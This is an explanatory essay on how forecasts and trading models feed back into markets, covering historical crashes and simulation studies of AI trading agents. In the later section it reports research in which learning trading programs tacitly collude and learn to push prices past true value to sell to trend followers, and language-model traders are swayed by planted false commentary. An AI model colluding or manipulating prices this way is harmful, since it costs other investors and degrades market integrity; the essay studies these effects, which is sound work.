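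Suppose a stock has a daily volatility of 2%, and a trading program can predict price rises of 0.3%. In a pilot with orders for 0.01% of daily volume, the program's buying raises the price by about 0.02%, which leaves nearly all the profit. With orders for 10% of daily volume, its buying raises the price by about 0.63%, more than the predicted rise. A firm that assumed from the pilot that its trades don't affect the price would badly underestimate the effect of the larger orders, while a firm that scaled up the pilot's measured effect in proportion to order size would overestimate it, because orders 1,000 times as large raise the price only about 32 times as much.

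The pilot's effect is also hard to measure. To distinguish a price move of 1% of daily volatility from a day's ordinary fluctuations, the firm would need about 40,000 orders, or 160 years of trading at one order a day. For the larger orders, 40 would be enough. The firm can speed this up by trading many stocks and by measuring prices over minutes instead of days. The square-root rule is based mostly on large orders that traders execute in pieces, so it may fit very small orders less well.

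The rule also depends on other traders behaving much as before. A pilot may be too small for rivals to notice or profit from, but they have good reason to learn the trading patterns of a program that regularly buys 10% of the day's volume. Similarly, the forecasts of the navigation apps described earlier settled with 17 apps but not with 18.

A pilot can also be too short to show how people will respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that traffic may adjust to new route recommendations within hours, but loan applicants may take years to learn how to respond to a bank's new model. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no way to avoid the wait if developers can learn about such slow responses only from real deployments.

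### What helps, and what it costs

A *randomised holdout* is a group chosen by chance for whom the model is not used. Suppose the hospital with 1,000 flagged patients leaves 100 of them untreated. About 30 of them fall ill, compared with 3 if they had been treated, so the holdout causes about 27 extra infections. But the hospital learns that the untreated risk is roughly 20% to 40%, and avoids the 270 extra infections that would follow from dropping the treatment. The hospital has to choose the holdout patients at random. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that studying patients who received a score but no treatment isn't enough.

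A real holdout can be less harsh than this, because its members still get the care that doctors would give without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out the best holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. With synthetic data and 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two methods gave holdouts of about 10,300 and 13,300, with almost the same expected number of cases. The researchers advise choosing a holdout that is slightly too large over one that is too small. In their simplest model, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population 100 times larger needs a holdout only 10 times larger.

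Holdouts still face ethical objections. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that going without one can be worse, because everyone then gets less accurate scores. Ansari and colleagues reply that once doctors rely on a tool, withholding it may put patients at risk. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that regulation and practical constraints can also prevent a holdout. In a market there may be nobody to hold out, since all traders face the same price.

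Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the treatment's effect separately and use it to work out how many events the model prevented. Their method recovered the model's true accuracy in simulations. But it assumes that the researchers have measured everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill, which no data can confirm. When a treatment works very well, small errors in its estimated effect also change the correction a lot. If 30 of the 1,000 treated patients fall ill and the treatment prevents 90% of infections, 300 would have fallen ill without it. If it prevents 80%, that number is 150, and if it prevents 95%, it is 600.

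Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to some randomly chosen doctors and not others, then comparing their patients' outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. Only a handful of these trials exist, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. Many studies instead compare results before and after deployment, so they can't separate the model's effect from the effects of other changes. Trials of hurricane seeding had the same problem.

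Deliberately varying an intervention, as in dual control, can help when no one can be held out as a control group. A central bank or grid operator can randomly vary the size or timing of its actions and observe the results. But this means knowingly taking some actions that are worse than the best available. Participants may also respond differently to random variation than to a lasting policy change, which is Lucas's point again.

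*Simulators with responding participants* let developers try thousands of controllers without hurting anyone, but the simulated responses are only as realistic as the assumptions behind them. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how a population responded to a range of deployed models, and collecting one could be expensive or unethical. Matching past data is not enough to confirm a simulator's assumptions. In the inflation example, a simulator in which people always expect 2% inflation and one in which they gradually learn could fit the past equally well, but under the new policy the first would forecast 3% unemployment and the second 5%. Simulators are therefore more useful for finding bad controllers than for proving that a controller is safe.

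*Staged expansion* increases an intervention step by step and checks the results each time. A trading firm could go from 0.01% of daily volume to 10% in three tenfold steps and check whether its effect on prices roughly triples at each one. This delays the benefits, and it works only if the firm can still scale back. The choice of measurement also matters. An operator who watched how fast disturbances in the navigation apps' forecasts died out would have had some warning before the 18th app arrived, but one who watched only the average error might not have.

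### Can tests before deployment certify a controller?

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* warns that putting a medical model into use may invalidate its predictions. A more general argument concludes that no test before deployment can certify a controller for a reflexive system:

1. Whether the controller is safe depends on how other participants respond to it.
2. Their response to the controller at full scale does not exist until it operates at full scale.
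3. Tests before deployment can use only past records, simulations and small trials.
4. None of these can show what the full-scale response will be.

Therefore, no such test can show that the chance of the system leaving its acceptable range is below the required bound.

The first premise holds wherever other participants can amplify a small action. A short message, for example, can start a bank run. One objection is that a controller with little power may be safe however others respond. An agent that can trade only 0.01% of daily volume cannot move the price much with its own orders, which is a good reason to limit an agent's authority. But that limit doesn't restrict what others do in response to the agent.

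One objection to the second premise is that it leaves out experience with similar controllers. If other cities use the same traffic system, there are records of how their drivers responded. Some participants are also machines, and an engineer can read their settings. This objection is often right, but it is weaker when each new controller adds to the combined influence of the old ones.

A small trial, as in the third premise, can still produce a full-scale response among the people in it, for example if it covers every driver in one town. The remaining uncertainty is whether other towns are similar, which is a more ordinary statistical question. However, such a trial is a real deployment, and the town bears the risk. A global currency market also has no separate part in which to run such a trial.

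The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because engineers often certify things for conditions they have never tested. Testing alone is rarely enough. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below one in 10,000 per year, they would need about 30,000 independent years of trials without a failure, so they combine tests with a theory of how the system works. For a reflexive system, they need a theory of how people respond, and such theories are usually less reliable than theories of steel or electricity. But a rough theory may be enough if the controller has a wide margin of safety.

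Certification is therefore still possible under this argument, but it has to rest on assumptions about how people will respond. For the bridge, an engineer could certify that forecasts will settle at an update rate of 0.2 as long as the apps' combined influence stays below 9. Someone would then have to keep measuring that influence after deployment. Balcarcel and colleagues likewise say that approval before use is not enough for medical models that keep adapting, and call for frequent checks afterwards. US regulators' guidance provides for such monitoring, but van Amsterdam and colleagues find that it focuses mostly on predictive performance, which improved at the radiotherapy centre even as 200 more patients died.

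## Market crashes in which shared models drove the trading

In several market crashes, many firms used similar models to decide what to sell, and their selling produced losses that the models had treated as very unlikely. The models fitted past prices well, but those prices came mostly from calm periods, when few of the firms were selling at the same time.

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) defines its title term as the risk from shocks that a system's own participants create and amplify. Its example is London's Millennium footbridge, which swayed so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that it closed for over 18 months. Each walker pushes slightly sideways, and the pushes cancel out if people walk out of step. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, up to 156 walkers had little effect, but adding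 ten more made the sway grow sharply. Anyone who assumed that each person's steps were independent would have put the chance of a crowd moving together close to zero.

A trader who estimates risk only from past prices makes a similar mistake. Danielsson and Shin compare this to betting as if at roulette, where the odds don't depend on the bets, when the market is closer to poker. A later mathematical treatment, *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010), describes the actual level of risk as a fixed point, meaning the level that traders produce by acting on their perception of it. The self-consistent forecasts of a bank run work in much the same way.

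### A forced-selling spiral in numbers

Suppose ten funds each hold $100 million of the same shares, bought with $10 million of their own capital and $90 million of loans. Their lenders limit their *leverage*, the value of their shares divided by their capital, to ten. Every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 0.5%.

Bad news then lowers the price by 1%. Together the funds lose $10 million, a tenth of their capital, so they may now hold only $900 million of shares and have to sell $90 million. Those sales lower the price by another 0.45%, which forces the funds to sell $36 million more, and so on. By the time the selling stops, the price has fallen by about 1.7%. Each further fall is roughly the previous one multiplied by

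(leverage − 1) × value of shares held × price fall per dollar sold,

which is 9 × $1,000 million × 0.5% per $100 million, or 0.45.

If other buyers become cautious, $100 million of sales might lower the price by 1.2%. That makes the multiplier 1.08, so the first round of forced selling lowers the price by more than the bad news did. The price falls by about 6% in total, and the funds lose almost half their capital. The spiral stops only because the funds have fewer shares left to sell.

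A fund that tested only its own position would miss nearly all of this. If it held a tenth of the shares, its own multiplier at the original price effect would be 0.045, so it would expect a 1% fall to become 1.05%. The spiral can also start without pressure from lenders. As Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand explain in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, falling prices raise measured risk, and firms respond by cutting their holdings further.

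### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance was a way for pension funds and other institutions to share in a rising stock market while limiting their losses in a falling one. In a simplified version, an institution with $100 million wants never to have less than $80 million. It puts three times the difference, or $60 million, into shares and keeps $40 million in cash. If shares fall by 10%, it has $94 million left. The difference is now $14 million, so the rule allows only $42 million of shares, and the institution sells $12 million of the $54 million it still holds.

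The rule relies on a forecast that someone will always buy the shares at close to the last price, not on a forecast of whether shares will rise or fall. This is reasonable for one small seller, but by October 1987 institutions had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under such rules, according to the official US inquiry by the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). Many pension funds had also bought more shares because they expected the rules to protect them.

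Prices began to fall on Wednesday 14 October, after the government reported a larger trade deficit than investors expected and members of Congress proposed ending a tax benefit for takeovers. Portfolio insurers mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares. When this made futures unusually cheap, arbitrageurs bought them and sold the underlying shares, so the selling spread to the stock market. The insurers sold about $0.5 billion of futures on Wednesday, $1 billion on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday.

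The market had fallen by about 10%, and a typical portfolio insurance model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after such a fall. Even on the lowest estimate of insured assets, that meant $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had so far sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

Other traders could work out what the insurers still had to sell, and some sold first in the hope of buying back at lower prices. On Monday 19 October the insurers sold about $4 billion of futures, and three of them sold almost $2 billion of shares. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) recounts that a week earlier the *Wall Street Journal* had reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". The warning was correct but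 did not prevent the crash, and it may even have encouraged some traders to sell first.

Official bodies disagreed about how much of the fall the insurers caused. The Task Force gave them a prominent role. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where they traded most of their futures, had concluded in its 1987 report that they were a significant source of selling there, but only one of many, and did not by themselves explain the size of the crash. The futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, argued in its final report (CFTC, 1988) that the supposed cascade between futures and shares was at most a brief technical adjustment, which resulted from a general fall in prices and did not cause it. Trading in London gives this view some support, since shares there were down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened.

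A rough calculation suggests that the insurers' selling could have sustained itself even if other selling caused most of the fall. If their models called for selling 2% of their shares after each 1% fall, $60 billion of insured shares meant $1.2 billion of sales each time. They sold about $6 billion on Monday. If those sales lowered prices by 5 percentage points, less than a quarter of the day's decline, then each $1.2 billion lowered prices by about 1 point, and each 1% fall called for enough selling to cause another. With $90 billion of insured shares, the $6 billion of sales only had to lower prices by a little over 3 points.

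When the Chicago exchange stopped trading futures at 12:15 on Tuesday, most insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose by 125 points in 45 minutes. After futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The stoppage also removed the very low futures prices that had been frightening buyers of shares, so this was not a clean test of the insurers' effect. But these swings are hard to explain if the insurers' selling had no effect.

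### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private fund for wealthy and institutional investors. It mainly forecast that the prices of similar assets would move closer together. For example, if an older US government bond was slightly cheaper than a newly issued one, the fund could buy the older bond and short the newer one by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. The fund would profit if the gap narrowed, whether bond prices as a whole rose or fell.

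The gaps were small, so LTCM traded with borrowed money to increase its profits. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts the fund's returns at about 40% in both 1995 and 1996. Other firms copied its trades. According to Danielsson and Shin, this narrowed the gaps further, and firms borrowed more to maintain their profits.

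In July 1998, the investment bank Salomon Brothers disbanded its bond arbitrage desk. On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors moved into assets that were safe and easy to sell, which widened the price gaps between those assets and riskier ones. Funds that had bet on the gaps narrowing lost money and had to sell what they had bought and buy back what they had sold short. These trades widened the gaps further, causing more losses for everyone who held the same positions.

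LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August, which left it with $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets. Its assets were about 54 times its capital, whereas they would have been about 26 times the capital it had at the start of the year. A further loss of less than 2% of its assets would have used up its remaining capital. It could not sell quickly without moving prices against itself, because it held more than 10% of all outstanding contracts in a few futures markets. In late September, fourteen of its trading partners and lenders put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund.

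The President's Working Group found that LTCM's models underestimated both its risk and the effect of its own positions on prices. LTCM and other firms had estimated their risks from stable periods and expected that losses in different markets would be largely unrelated. This matched past experience, but in 1998 the same firms held losing positions in many markets and were trying to close them all at once.

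Danielsson and Shin think LTCM was not simply unlucky, because so much borrowing and copying made a collapse nearly certain sooner or later. To forecast it, someone would have needed to know how much the copying firms held, and LTCM told even its own lenders little about its positions. Similar forced trading soon appeared elsewhere, although *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability* (Alquist and Lewis, 2025), a review co-written by an economist at the hedge fund industry's association, concludes that LTCM's near-collapse was an isolated case. In October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 within two days, probably because many traders had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets and were now trying to repay their loans.

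### The quantitative funds in August 2007

By 2007 many hedge funds used statistical models to rank shares by expected performance. A *market-neutral* fund bought the shares its model ranked highly and sold short an equal value of those it ranked poorly, so a general rise or fall in the market had little effect on its profits.

Funds with similar rankings were still exposed to each other. When one of them closed its positions, it sold the highly ranked shares and bought back the poorly ranked ones. Suppose its trades lowered the price of the highly ranked shares by 1% and raised the price of the others by 1%. Another fund with $100 million of capital, which had bought $400 million of the highly ranked shares and sold short $400 million of the poorly ranked ones, would lose $4 million on each side, or 8% of its capital, even if the market as a whole barely moved that day.

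Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that the losses in the week of 6 August began when one or more large portfolios closed their positions very quickly, probably because a firm with losses elsewhere needed cash or wanted to reduce its risk. On their account, this caused losses at similar funds, which then cut their own positions.

Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they calculated what typical strategies would have earned. One strategy bought shares that had recently fallen and sold short those that had recently risen. Without borrowing, it lost about 7% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained about 6% on Friday. Price moves caused by bad news about the companies would be unlikely to reverse so fast, but those caused by forced selling often reverse when the selling ends. A fund that followed its risk limits and sold on Thursday missed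 the recovery and was left with a lasting loss.

In a follow-up with more detailed data, Khandani and Lo (2011) traced the selling to 45 minutes on 1 August and the period from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also inferred that some firms that normally profit by standing ready to buy and sell withdrew starting on 8 August, so the remaining sellers moved prices further. The evidence is indirect, but the timing is quite specific, and the sudden losses and recovery fit the explanation well.

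### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish. This rule relied on a simple forecast that a busy market can absorb more sales.

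High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They also traded rapidly with each other, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts. The higher volume made the mutual fund's program sell faster, and the price fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

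During the 13 minutes of rapid decline, longer-term sellers sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts, while longer-term buyers took only about 50,000. That left 30,000 for short-term traders, who would buy only at much lower prices. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down. The recovery began after an automatic five-second pause in futures trading.

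The mutual fund finished its sale in about 20 minutes. It had needed more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts on another occasion in the previous 12 months, so past experience was little help in predicting what the program would do on a day with few buyers and high volume.

The official report by US regulators gave this sale a central role, but not everyone thought it was enough to explain the crash. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had worried traders all day, and buyers were already scarce. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said these orders had contributed to the crash. These causes are compatible, because a large order, a shortage of buyers and misleading signals about supply would each make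 the others worse.

### A scenario that was not a prediction

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced large numbers of white-collar workers, whose lost spending has caused an economic crisis. The preface, which OODA Loop reproduces under the same title, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

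On Monday the Dow fell by over 800 points, or less than 2%, and only 27% of stocks rose. In *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, the market commentator DePorre (2026) called the essay the primary reason. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the week's dip as perhaps the first "partly caused" by a self-published work of fiction. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

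The size of the essay's effect is uncertain. Investors were also reacting that day to news about tariffs and to announcements by individual companies. The essay came out on a Sunday, when the US stock market was closed, so Monday's opening prices reflected it together with any other weekend news. It also added to existing fears, since a warning to white-collar workers by the AI executive Matt Shumer had drawn 85 million views earlier that month, according to Fortune (2026). The financial writer Herb Greenberg took the fall as a sign of how fragile share prices already were (*How Dangerous Is This Market?*). To isolate the essay's effect, an analyst would have to compare companies it described as losers with others that were equally exposed to the tariffs and had made no announcements of their own.

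Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal that week accusing the scenario's writers of ignoring basic macroeconomics. The firm may be right, but a scenario based on bad economics can still move prices. A trader who finds it absurd has reason to sell if enough other people are likely to take it seriously. The label made little difference, because a story that assigns no probability to its events can still change how probable readers think they are.

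The effect was also narrower than in a bank run. Lower share prices do not by themselves make AI agents replace office workers, so the essay could move the market without making its scenario much more likely. Unlike the portfolio insurers, its readers were not following rules that required them to sell more as prices fell.

### When trading on forecasts steadies prices

On most days, trading on forecasts corrects prices. A trader who thinks a $9 share is worth $10 buys it, which moves the price towards $10. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who push prices away from their proper level must on average buy high and sell low, and so lose money.

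There is good evidence that trading programs usually help other investors too. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange that made such trading easier. The exchange introduced the change for different shares at different times, so the researchers could compare shares with and without it. More algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell (the *spread*), especially for large companies. It also made quoted prices more informative.

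*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that high-frequency traders on average traded in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. This held even on the most volatile days, though a day's average can hide a few very bad minutes. The President's Working Group says that active traders such as hedge funds can make markets more liquid and efficient, and Alquist and Lewis agree. Even the arbitrageurs of 1987 were normally useful, because they kept the prices of futures and shares in line.

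Friedman's argument has two gaps that mattered in these crashes. Portfolio insurers accepted selling low and buying high as the price of protection. Traders who sold ahead of them could profit by pushing prices further from their proper level, as long as they bought back before the recovery.

How traders respond to a fall in price largely determines whether trading on forecasts corrects an error or amplifies it. A fall attracts buyers who trade on their own estimates of value and can wait, but it drives out traders who have borrowed heavily or who follow a rule that requires them to sell. In the spiral described earlier, prices stay fairly stable as long as the buyers can absorb these forced sales. Danielsson and Shin expect little feedback when traders are small or hold diverse positions, and much more when a common opinion has led them to similar positions.

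A crash like this can happen without borrowing. The mutual fund in 2010 was a single seller protecting shares it owned, but its order was very large for the number of buyers and its program ignored the price. Firms don't need to share a model either, since separately trained trading programs have learned to act alike in some experiments. A firm can check its own borrowing and selling rules before it trades, but it usually can't see how many others hold the same positions.

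A seller can sometimes attract buyers by explaining why it is selling. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* quotes the economist Merton Miller, who thought investors in 1987 could not tell portfolio insurers, who sold because of a rule, from people who knew something bad about the shares. If the insurers had announced their sales beforehand, a practice known as sunshine trading, buyers might have come forward sooner. But an announcement also helps traders who want to sell first, and in 1987 some traders sold first after only guessing what the insurers had to sell. Sunshine trading is therefore safer for a seller who can wait or cancel the sale than for one who has to sell at any price.

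## What AI trading agents do to prices

The programs in those crashes mostly followed rules that people had written. Newer trading agents can learn their own rules by trial and error, or use a language model to read the news and decide what to buy. Few public records identify which trades come from such agents, so most evidence about their effect on prices comes from simulations.

### A market with two learning speculators

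*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market with two speculators. In each round they trade a new asset, and both know what it will be worth when the round ends. Noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price falls below the asset's usual value. A market maker sees the speculators' and noise traders' combined orders, but not who placed which. It sets a price that keeps its pricing errors and its holdings small.

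The speculators' own orders move the price against them. Suppose the asset is usually worth $100 but will be worth $112 this time, and each 1,000 units that the speculators buy raise the price by $1. Leaving out the random orders, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Speculators' behaviour | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 each | $108 | $16,000 each |
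| Both act as a cartel | 3,000 each | $106 | $18,000 each |
| One breaks from the cartel | 4,500 and 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

The first two rows are the benchmarks Dou and colleagues use. In competition, neither speculator can earn more by changing only its own order. A cartel earns more by buying less, which leaves the price further from the true value. But either member could gain $2,250 by breaking the agreement for one round, so human cartels usually need to communicate and punish cheating.

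Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last round's price and value and the current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

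new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

At first the program often chooses order sizes at random, but it increasingly chooses the size with the highest estimate. The programs cannot communicate, and their instructions contain nothing about cooperation. The researchers ran each version of the market 1,000 times, stopping each run once neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. This took between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds.

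### Two routes to collusion

In a market with little noise and many investors who ignored news, the AI trading programs earned profits about three quarters of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. This was about 10% more than speculators would earn if they competed instead of colluding.

They did this with a *price-trigger strategy*. Both programs placed cautious orders as long as the last price was close to what cautious trading would produce, and aggressive orders if it was much further from the usual value. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order for a single round, it earned more at the other's expense. In the next round, both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also moved the price with unexpected random orders. The programs did not react to a very small move, but reacted about equally strongly to three larger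 moves of different sizes. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, the extra profit disappeared.

Neither program has any concept of punishment. During the early random trading, aggressive orders look best in every situation, so both programs start out aggressive. But an aggressive order after a moderate price leads to an extreme price and a less profitable next round, and the estimates in each table gradually come to reflect this. Eventually a cautious order has the higher estimate after a moderate price, and both programs switch to it. Aggressive orders still look best after an extreme price, which makes cheating unprofitable.

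When noise was high, the programs also earned more than they would have by competing, but they did not react when the researchers forced one of them to cheat. Their higher profits came from a learning error. Suppose random orders happen to move the price against a program's large order. The program records a big loss and stops placing such orders, so it never learns that the loss was bad luck. If it had been lucky, it would have kept placing them until its estimate came down to the true average. Bad luck causes the biggest losses on large orders, so both programs abandon them too early, and this excessive caution happens to benefit them both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and the price-trigger route "artificial intelligence".

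Both routes make prices less informative and the market less liquid. Programs that use price triggers profit mainly from the investors who ignore news, while those that rely on learning errors profit mainly from the noise traders. Programs that forget old results more slowly make fewer of these errors, but competition may not push firms to use them. In an experiment where the programs chose how fast to forget, they often settled on a cruder setting, even though a single program could have gained by switching to a better one.

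The programs' behavior at intermediate noise levels is less clear. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says the programs collude at low and high noise but not in between. The paper itself reports profits above the competitive level at every noise level, with the lowest profits at intermediate levels.

### Pushing prices past the true value

The programs in the first paper only react to past results. In a second paper, which Goldstein summarises, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave the programs some ability to plan by anticipating how the market would develop. They also included trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising.

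Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $110. The planning programs buy together and push the price to, say, $115, while trend followers join in. The programs then sell to the trend followers at prices above $110, and the price falls back to $110. The programs learned this pattern without communicating, and something like a price trigger sustains it. One program could spoil the scheme for the others by selling early, so each has to learn that selling early does not pay.

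These programs profit by causing what they predict, because their own trades set off the trend followers' predictable response. This threatens stability more than the cautious trading in the first paper, because prices swing further than the news justifies. The experiment shows that such programs can learn to manipulate a price, but Goldstein gives no figures for the size of the overshoot, so it doesn't show how far they would move a real price.

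Goldstein argues that these experiments should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because the programs cannot distinguish a laboratory from a market. That is true of a Q-learning table, but the rest of the market is still simulated, and the programs' strategies depend on how the other traders in it behave.

### Language models as traders

A language model can read a description of a market and place an order without first practicing for millions of rounds. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether different language models make the same trades. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining parts were correlated across models, more strongly for more capable pairs. Whether two models came from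 the same company made no significant difference.

Because of these correlations, the models' errors would only partly cancel out across a group. Averaging any number of models would remove at most about half of the variance in a single model's unexplained trading. The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests, because the 21 pairs come from the same seven models and so are not independent.

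AI agents that trade alike can still keep prices close to an asset's value. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed random traders with copies of one of three language models from Anthropic and Google. The more language-model traders there were, the more closely the price followed the value. When all the traders were language models, the price differed from the value by 1.3 to 2.1 on average.

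The researchers then added eight pieces of false commentary to every round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. Adding language-model traders now made prices less accurate, and the average error rose to between five and seven times its baseline level. Only 42% to 68% of the models' orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the commentary was harmless.

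This is a harsh test, since all the commentary told the models to trade on the lower figure. But the first test was easier than a real market, because the models could see the asset's true value, which real traders never can. The tested models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be better at rejecting false commentary, but if correlation does rise with capability, they would be more likely to make the same mistake when they fail.

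Some evidence also suggests that language models herd less than people. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a version of a laboratory experiment in which participants trade one after another. Each participant has a private clue about an asset's value and can see the earlier trades. The models relied mostly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than people had. They did herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

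These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. In the laboratory, herding means copying other traders, but a model that never copies anyone can still place the same order as many others if they all interpret the same news in the same way. Private clues lead traders in the experiment to place different orders, whereas many real trading agents would have much the same information.

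### An estimate of how much AI amplifies losses

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, tried to put a number on this danger. In their model, AI traders share some of their errors. If a shared error makes them too pessimistic, they sell together and the price falls. The lower price does real damage, for example by making it harder for a company to borrow, and AI systems retrained on the new data become more pessimistic still. The strength of this loop is

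r = φ × ρ × β ÷ λ,

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the correlation between their signals, β is how strongly prices feed back into real values, and λ is price impact, or how far an order moves the price. An initial loss grows by a factor of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r).

Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $118 to $154. If β is zero, r is also zero, and shared errors make prices more volatile but the losses do not cause further losses.

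Dividing by price impact is puzzling because it means that losses grow more when each order moves the price less, the opposite of what happened in the forced-selling spiral described earlier. The formula might be defensible if traders place much larger orders when each one moves the price less, but Meng and Chen's explanation does not match their definition of λ. They define it as the inverse of market depth, then describe a fall in λ as a loss of depth. The division matters for the result because their estimates of φ, ρ and β (0.70, 0.60 and 0.28) multiply to about 0.12, so λ would have to be between about 0.34 and 0.78 for r to be between 0.15 and 0.35.

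The estimate of AI use is also indirect. Meng and Chen infer the 70% figure from how similar large US investment managers' portfolios have become, based on 99.5 million shareholdings from the managers' mandatory quarterly reports. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2017–2022. They also counted the company filings that mention "artificial intelligence", which rose from 196 in 2013 to at least 10,000 a year from 2021.

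Portfolios can become more similar without AI, for instance because more money tracks share indexes or because a few technology companies have grown very large. The keyword count covers filings by companies of every kind, and a company that mentions AI may not use it to trade. Two series that both rise over a decade will be correlated whether or not one causes the other.

Meng and Chen know about these problems and tried to isolate the effect of AI. To approximate each manager's exposure to AI, they combined the manager's early holdings of the 50 most widely held shares with the later trend among other managers. They found that this measure still worked among managers with no index-tracking holdings, and that mentions of other fashionable topics, such as blockchain, did not produce the same result. But their main statistical check shows that the measure predicts how similar a manager's portfolio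 is to other managers' portfolios. A manager who already held popular shares might well become more similar to other managers without using any AI.

The feedback estimate is the weakest of the three. Meng and Chen compared share prices with values based on analysts' forecasts, and found that about 28% of any gap remained in the next period. They treat this as the strength of feedback from prices to real values. But a gap can also last without any feedback if analysts are slow to take in news that traders already know. Meng and Chen acknowledge that their figure mixes these effects. If only half of it were true feedback, and everything else stayed the same, losses would grow by 8% to 21% instead of 18% to 54%. The published range is therefore best treated as an illustration of how such a loop could work.

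### Household savings managed by agents

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models AI agents that manage households' savings. Thousands of simulated clients invest in 20 large US companies, with real share returns from 1990 to 2022 as the starting point. Each client's agent forms views about the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately.

Half of the agents try to keep the portfolio's volatility below a limit. If a client's limit is 12% a year and measured volatility rises to 18%, the agent sells a third of the shares. Some agents also halve a client's shareholdings after the portfolio falls more than 15% from its peak. Each rule is sensible for a single client, but the agents all measure risk from the same prices and in nearly the same way. Many of them therefore sell at once, and their selling raises the measured risk.

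In Kohli's model, when agents managed 5% of the market, their own trading had a 1% chance of pushing the market down by more than 1.4% over five days. That threshold, Kohli's main measure, was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as in a version of the model where advisers with identical views reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, even when agents managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the problem.

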